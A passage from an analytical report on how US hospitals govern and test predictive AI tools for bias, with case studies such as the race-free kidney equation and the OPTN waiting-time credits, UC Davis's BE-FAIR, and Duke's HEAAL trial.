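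In other cases, liability may encourage testing. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that hospitals have lawyers and quality teams working to keep clinical care safe, but face less pressure over scheduling and billing tools. Consistent with this, the 2023 survey found that hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test their models than those that used them for billing. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly consider administrative tools low-risk.

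Billing and scheduling tools can do serious harm. A billing model could send a patient's debt to a collection agency sooner, and a scheduling model could double-book a patient, who may then get only a few minutes with the doctor. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose by 25 percentage points, the fastest growth of any use in the survey.

### Who knows what is running

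A hospital has to know which tools it has before it can test them. Hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of more than nine different uses, from reading scans to writing discharge summaries, and a single use can involve several products.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large change in one year may partly reflect differences in how hospitals answered the survey. But 21% of hospitals in the 2024 survey also didn't know how many of their models they had tested for bias. Hospitals would know who developed their models and how many they had tested if they kept an inventory listing each tool's purpose, supplier, version, last test and responsible person.

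Hospitals often divide responsibility for assessing their tools. In 2024, 74% of those with predictive models said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them. Two-thirds had a special committee, and 60% named department leaders. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. Sharing responsibility works if each group has a clear task, but otherwise each may assume that another has evaluated the model.

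The survey covers who evaluates models but not who can switch them off. If a committee finds that an alert misses too many patients, the head of the emergency department may still want to keep it, and the IT department may act only on an executive's order. Before putting a tool into use, hospitals can prevent this deadlock by naming the person who decides whether to switch it off.

Even well-funded hospitals differ greatly in how they oversee AI tools. Nong interviewed staff at 13 academic medical centres and found that some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision to one person. Only four described any consideration of equity. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes three types of oversight at such centres, "well-defined, emerging, and interpersonal", and says the type depends on the centre's resources. Informal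 oversight can work while a trusted expert is there, but it may end when that person leaves.

### Sharing the work

Large health systems already share some of the work, since one team can test a model for several hospitals. This may help explain why so many for-profit hospitals report testing for bias, although a chain's head office may have given the same answers for all its hospitals. Each hospital still needs some local validation.

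Independent hospitals would need outside help to do the same. Nong suggests modelling this help on the regional extension centres, which helped hospitals and clinics adopt electronic records. She considers them very effective, especially for organisations with few resources. That experience is encouraging, but installing a record system is a different task from testing whether an algorithm works equally well for different patients.

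Several shared efforts are under way. The Health AI Partnership runs a network of healthcare organisations that work on using AI responsibly, and Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build their skills. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its error-reporting network to problems with AI (Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Shared reports could reveal a fault that looks like an isolated mistake at each hospital, but only if staff notice the mistakes. When an alert fails to flag a patient, the failure may go unreported. There is little evidence yet on whether such efforts lead to more testing or better care.

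Tiered review reduces the work by matching the depth of each check to the possible harm. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A small hospital might divide the work like this:

| Tool | What the hospital checks itself | What it shares with other hospitals |
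|---|---|---|
| Predictor of missed appointments | How staff use the score, and whether flagged patients get shorter visits | Comparison of errors between patient groups |
| Note-writing assistant | A sample of signed notes each month | Repeated tests on a fixed set of recordings |
| Sepsis alert | Missed cases and false alarms during a trial with hidden scores | Sensitivity in each group, using combined data |

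Such a system depends on putting tools in the right tier. A hospital that automatically treated every administrative tool as low-risk would repeat the mistake Nong and colleagues describe. Hospitals should also move a tool to a higher tier if staff start using it for more serious decisions.

Better contracts could help with vendor access. Black Book advises hospitals to include audit rights in every vendor agreement, and Runquist offers sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying. There is no evidence yet that these proposals have changed vendors' behaviour. Small hospitals might have more success negotiating together. The contract should let the hospital test the tool and publish the results, and require the vendor to disclose the label and announce updates. These rights achieve little if nobody at the hospital has time to use them.

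Organisations that fund AI could make testing a condition of funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite medical journal editors as a precedent. In 2005, the editors made registration a condition of publishing clinical trials, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. The editors could enforce the rule because researchers wanted to publish. Health grant programmes have similar power over hospitals that want their money, and their grants could cover the cost of testing.

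Funders would also need to commit hospitals to publishing an audit before anyone knows its results. Eticas delivered its audit of the Latin American child-risk system in March 2020, but the organisations that commissioned it never released the report. The audit had found that the system missed about a quarter of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

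## Equity assessments that changed a tool or the care patients received

Finding that a tool serves some patients worse than others does not help them until someone changes the tool or the way staff use it. Even then, their care may not improve. The published cases are easier to compare using a test with three rungs:

1. The assessment found a problem.
2. Someone changed the tool or how staff used it.
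3. Patients' care measurably improved.

The cases below include BE-FAIR and HEAAL, two procedures that American health systems have written for assessing equity.

| Case | Problem found | Tool or its use changed | Care measurably improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US kidney equation and transplant waiting times | Yes | Yes | Yes, Black candidates received more transplants |
| Heart failure care at San Francisco General | Yes, in patients' outcomes | Yes, with a new tool and new services | Probably, but the tool's own effect is unknown |
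| BE-FAIR at UC Davis Health | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| 2019 audit of the cost-based algorithm | Yes | Only in experiments on stored data | No evidence |
| HEAAL at Duke Health | The test was of the procedure's usability | No evidence | Not measured |
| NHS trial of impact assessments | No published results | No evidence | No evidence |

In *Equity at the point of care*, Gao and Xie (2026) argue that a more accurate model does not count as better care. They focus on emergencies in childbirth, where a few minutes' delay can be fatal. They want hospitals to record when an alert appeared, when a clinician assessed the patient, and when blood or an operating room was ready, and then to compare the delays between groups. They offer no results from a hospital that has tried this, but their proposal shows what evidence is needed to establish that care improved.

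### How race entered the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly.

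The first widely used equation came from a 1999 American study. Only 187 of its 1,628 participants were Black, and staff assigned each participant's race without explicit criteria, probably by skin color (*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*). Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function, so the equation raised every Black patient's result by 21.2%. A successor published in 2009 raised it by 15.9% (*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*). The 1999 researchers attributed the higher creatinine to greater muscle mass, an explanation that Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

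A higher result makes the kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated GFR is 20 or below, and people who have waited longer generally get higher priority. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation was

GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

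For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, this formula gives 18.5 if he is white and 21.4 if he is Black. The white man could start building up waiting time, but the Black man could not do so until his kidneys got worse or he started dialysis.

### The review and the 2021 equation

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, set up a task force to review the race term. Over ten months it identified 26 ways of estimating kidney function and narrowed them to five. The task force compared their accuracy, their consequences for care, how easily laboratories could adopt them, and how well they served patients.

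This was a professional review of a formula, not a formal algorithmic impact assessment. Like one, though, it compared alternatives and described how each would affect patients. The members could not order laboratories to change, but their two organisations had great influence over kidney care.

Opinion was divided. Obayemi and colleagues report that some participants saw removing race as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it unscientific to sort patients into two racial groups in the first place. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race. For the same man, it is

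GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

The result is now 19.7, whatever his race, so he can start building up waiting time.

The researchers who developed the new equation had fitted it again to the original data, because simply deleting the race term would have caused larger errors for Black patients. They compared the options in 4,050 people whose kidney function had been measured directly. The median errors were:

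| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's errors for Black patients are about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction. It is less accurate for everyone else, and the difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6. An auditor who wanted equal errors in both groups would therefore have preferred the old equation. The task force also wanted a formula that did not use race, that every laboratory could adopt immediately, and whose consequences did not fall disproportionately on one group.

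Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the study also could not reliably show how accurate either equation was for Black patients near the threshold of 20, who are closest to needing a transplant.

### A possible cost to other patients

The new equation gives slightly higher estimates of kidney function for people who are not Black, which may have the unintended effect that some of them no longer meet the definition of chronic kidney disease. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis. Williams argues that the old equation was fair because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function.

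That is a serious objection because it concerns what doctors most want to know, how well the kidneys work. But the projection counts diagnoses, so it does not show how many people would be harmed. Some patients may have been healthy enough not to need the diagnosis, while others could miss early treatment. Measuring the harm would require following these patients over time.

A second blood test would reduce the problem. Without using race, equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter, are more accurate than equations that use creatinine alone, and they leave a smaller difference between the groups. The task force recommended using cystatin C more widely, especially to confirm results in people at risk of kidney disease.

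### Giving patients their waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 27, 2022. The change helped future patients but did not restore the time that patients already on the waiting list had lost. From January 5, 2023, the OPTN therefore also required every kidney transplant programme to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term (Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

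Each programme had a year to tell all its candidates about the policy, check its whole waiting list, and request a correction for everyone eligible. Staff looked for an old laboratory result that was above 20 with the race term but 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time would then start from the date of that result. By January 3, 2024, every programme had to formally confirm that it had notified its candidates and submitted the corrections (OPTN (2024)).

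More than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit by June 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, a large share of the average three-to-five-year wait. The credits totaled 51,061 years (HCPLive, 2026), or about 2.4 years per person. This average is higher than the median because a few candidates received very large credits, in one case more than 21 years.

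A team led by Rohan Khazanchi of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston studied whether the credits led to transplants. They used national records from January 2022 to June 2025 to compare trends in transplant rates before and after the policy. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Mass General Brigham, which includes the hospital, reports that the rate rose both for Black patients listed before starting dialysis and for those listed after.

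This is good evidence that care improved, although it is not as strong as a randomised trial, because something else that changed in early 2023 could have affected the result. However, a general improvement in transplant services should have helped other patients too, and their rate did not change significantly. The increase of 5.3 is a better guide to the policy's effect than the 7,484 credited candidates who received a kidney, because many of them would have received one anyway.

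Since donated kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves others down. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who was not involved in the study, wrote that the results suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. Total transplants were growing during this period, which made it easier to help one group without lowering another's transplant rate. Other candidates might still have gained slightly more from this growth without the policy.

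### Patients the correction did not reach

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some of the rest had never lost time, for example because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Others may have qualified but had no old test result to prove it.

Obayemi and colleagues studied the correction at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The national network had identified 274 of its candidates for review:

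| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---:|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result in the centre's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the waiting list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

By July 2024, 27 of the 109 credited patients had received a kidney. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. The claim is plausible, because many patients die on dialysis, but their study did not compare survival with and without the credits.

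Missing records can cause a remedy to repeat part of the original problem. A patient who saw doctors regularly has more old test results than one who could not afford to. The credit therefore depends partly on past access to care, as did the scores in the 2019 cost-based algorithm. Results may also be scattered among emergency departments, clinics and private laboratories whose records the transplant centre cannot see.

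How hard a centre searches for old results may also matter. Obayemi and colleagues cite studies from other hospitals in which 26% to 54% of candidates received credit. Transplant researcher Jesse Schold also found differences between centres in national data, and said some centres might have been better at finding old results, while others might have had more patients who qualified (Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide who can help them request old records.

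In June 2025 an OPTN committee proposed stricter rules. Programmes would have to write down which sources they search, tell every candidate whether they found a qualifying result, and report the network's decision to the patient within ten business days. According to Poff's briefing, written procedures would make the search more consistent. They would also help patients notice when a programme had not looked hard enough.

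After the initial jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month (HealthDay). At that pace, the jump would disappear in a little over four years. Waiting-time credit also cannot help patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, said the policy had repaid a historical debt, and that getting onto the waiting list remained the main difficulty (HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*).

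Responsibility for the earlier harm is still in dispute after the correction. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether a lawsuit over the race-based calculations could proceed as a class action. The defendants are the United Network for Organ Sharing, which helps run the waiting list, and the Cedars-Sinai medical centre in Los Angeles (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026)).

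### UC Davis Health's check of its own model

UC Davis Health in California built a model to find patients who might benefit from care management, which is also what hospitals used the 2019 cost-based algorithm for. The model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Staff contact high-scoring patients if their primary care clinician agrees that the programme could help.

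A team of health equity, technology and population health specialists met over two years to develop BE-FAIR, a procedure for assessing the model. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes its nine steps. The team begins by setting equity goals, involving people who know the affected communities, and reviewing how the health system has treated those communities. It then breaks down the data by group, chooses the model's inputs, and tests how well the predictions fit each group. In the last three steps, it adapts the outreach to patients' needs, keeps monitoring the results, and takes up wider causes of inequality with the health system's leaders.

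When tested on records from 114,311 patients, the model underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients, compared with white patients. It also underestimated the risk for people in poorer and less healthy neighbourhoods. The team's logistic regression implies that Black and Hispanic patients each had about 14% higher odds of hospitalisation than white patients with the same predicted risk, and that multiracial patients had about 28% higher odds. These gaps are smaller than those in the 2019 audit, but they could still affect who gets a call when staff can't contact everyone.

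The team responded by choosing a new score threshold for the programme and improving how it collected data, according to UC Davis Health (2025). During the project, some patients had also said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, a problem that testing the model's accuracy would not have uncovered. In response, staff began calling at different times.

Changing the threshold is a limited remedy because it leaves the scores unchanged. A lower threshold brings in more patients whose risk the model underestimates, but also more patients from every other group. If the programme does not have enough staff to contact them all, someone still has to decide whom to contact first. Recalibrating the scores would address the error more directly.

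BE-FAIR clearly reached the second rung. Its main results measure prediction accuracy, not whether more Black or Hispanic patients joined the programme or whether those who joined stayed out of hospital. UC Davis Health could find out by comparing enrolment and later emergency visits before and after the change. The evaluation was a first-party audit led by the health system's chief of population health.

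The choice of label, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, also needs to be checked. The health system had already decided that it wanted to reduce hospital stays and emergency visits, so the team did not choose what the model would predict. Hospital stays and emergency visits reflect illness more closely than cost does, but someone who avoids hospitals because of mistrust or lack of transport could be very ill and still appear to be at low risk.

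### Closing a gap in San Francisco

At Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, the assessment began with patients' outcomes rather than an algorithm. Heart failure was the leading cause of hospital stays in its network, which serves many people with public insurance or none. In 2018, 33.5% of Black heart failure patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 28.1% of all heart failure patients (Zuckerberg San Francisco General (2024)). The difference appeared to be growing.

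The hospital introduced software that guided staff through standard treatment and an algorithm that identified the patients most likely to be readmitted. A team contacted those patients after they went home and helped with social as well as medical problems. By the end of 2023, the overall readmission rate had fallen from 27.9% to 23.9%, and the gap between Black patients and the general patient population had closed.

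This is one of the few cases in which a hospital measured a change in what happened to patients. However, the hospital compared earlier years with later ones, and the pandemic changed hospital use during that time. The programme also combined several measures, so it is unclear how much the algorithm contributed. A phone call from a nurse might have helped these patients even if staff had chosen them with a paper checklist.

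The hospital had a financial reason to act because it risked losing $1.2 million a year if it missed its readmission targets. Most hospitals that find a biased algorithm have no comparable payment that depends on fixing it.

### HEAAL: a full procedure without patient results

BE-FAIR grew out of one health system's work on a single model, while the Health AI Partnership set out to write a procedure for any hospital and any AI tool. It had earlier interviewed 89 people, including 13 specialists in AI ethics and bias, and found no agreement on the best way to assess a tool's effect on health inequality.

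Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2023) describe how the partnership developed HEAAL over seven months in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*. Six people drafted the content: a clinician, a computer scientist, a social scientist who studies technology, a project manager, a lawyer and a community representative. Another 77 people, from ten healthcare organisations and four partner organisations, discussed real cases at a workshop. NewYork-Presbyterian presented a model that predicts depression after childbirth, and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation in Dallas presented one that sorts patients into groups with similar needs.

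HEAAL covers five areas:

- **Accountability:** named people watch for harm.
- **Fairness:** the tool works equally well for disadvantaged groups.
- **Fitness for purpose:** it solves a problem those groups have.
- **Reliability and validity:** it meets targets set in advance.
- **Transparency:** staff and patients know how it works and what the risks are.

The partnership considered a sixth area, law and regulation, but dropped it because the rules differ too much between places and uses.

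The procedures follow eight decisions that a hospital makes about a tool:

| Decision | Procedures for an existing tool | Procedures for a new tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choose a problem to solve | 2 | 2 |
| Define the tool's scope and intended use | 13 | 5 |
| Set measures of success | 2 | 2 |
| Design how staff will use it | 5 | 5 |
| Test its safety, effectiveness and equity | 6 | 11 |
| Introduce it | 3 | 3 |
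| Monitor it | 3 | 3 |
| Update or withdraw it | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** | **34** |

Before choosing an existing tool, a hospital must examine the data used to train it. The hospital checks whether disadvantaged groups are missing from the data, whether the label the tool was trained to predict is biased, and whether the records measure illness less accurately for some patients. A hospital that builds its own tool makes these checks later, during development.

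Data scientists at Duke Health in North Carolina tried two drafts on a model the health system had built to predict sepsis in children. The first draft arranged the steps by area, which made the team repeat some analyses and do others too early or too late. The partnership then rearranged the steps in the order of the eight decisions. After testing the second draft, the project manager said it took quite a bit of work but was reasonable, and that it helped reveal possible gaps in algorithms.

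This testing improved the instructions but did not measure whether children received better care. It also involved a model built by the same health system, but most hospitals buy their tools and may not be able to get the training data needed for several of the 13 early steps. The other two teams planned to apply HEAAL to their own models and publish the results.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals could not apply every step to every tool without substantial help. They also want each hospital to assess a tool itself, even if another hospital already has. They warn that hospitals could use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp" by choosing which groups or results to report. As a safeguard, they suggest registering assessments publicly before they begin, as researchers do with clinical trials.

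HEAAL's most useful idea is that a model can be fair even when patients' care is not. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have kidney disease, and a model correctly flags 80 in each. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in group A but only 50 in group B. In the hospital's records, about 40 of the 80 correct warnings in group B will look like false alarms. An auditor relying on those records might reject a model that could have found the undiagnosed patients. Kim and colleagues recommend contacting and testing everyone the model flags, which would help the patients and give the auditor better data.

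### What the successful cases have in common

The kidney correction, the San Francisco programme and BE-FAIR all had data on what happened to patients. In each case, people also knew what to do about the problem, such as recalculating a waiting time, calling patients after they went home or changing a threshold. The organisations responsible had the authority to act, since OPTN could give orders to every kidney transplant programme in the country and the two health systems controlled their own tools and services.

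Authority looks especially important in the 2019 audit of the cost-based algorithm. The researchers had excellent data and showed that a different label would help, but they could not change the manufacturer's product or tell hospitals to stop using it.

This explanation is plausible, but three successful cases cannot establish it, because many failed projects may also have had good data, a clear remedy and a powerful owner. To find out whether these features make success more likely, researchers would need to know how often they were present in assessments that changed nothing.

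Organisations rarely publish such failures. Suppose 100 hospitals assess a tool and 20 of them improve care as a result. If half of the successful hospitals publish, but only one in twenty of the others do, there will be 10 reports of success and 4 of failure. A reader would see a success rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

There is some reason to suspect a similar distortion in the research literature. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, 85% of the studies reported that their method reduced bias, 8% reported that it was ineffective and 5% that it had no effect. The studies used past data, so researchers could try several methods and report the one that worked best. The high success rate might also mean that reducing bias in stored data is fairly easy. Readers cannot tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right, and a hospital could not tell from either explanation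 whether its patients will benefit.

The kidney correction is less vulnerable to this problem than the other cases. Every transplant programme had to take part, including those that did the work badly, and researchers could study the results in national records without relying on hospitals to report their successes. The same records could help test the explanation about authority and resources. Researchers could compare centres that assigned staff to search for old laboratory results with those that did not, adjusting for differences between their patients. If the centres with dedicated staff found many more eligible candidates, that would be much better evidence than another hospital's account of its own success.
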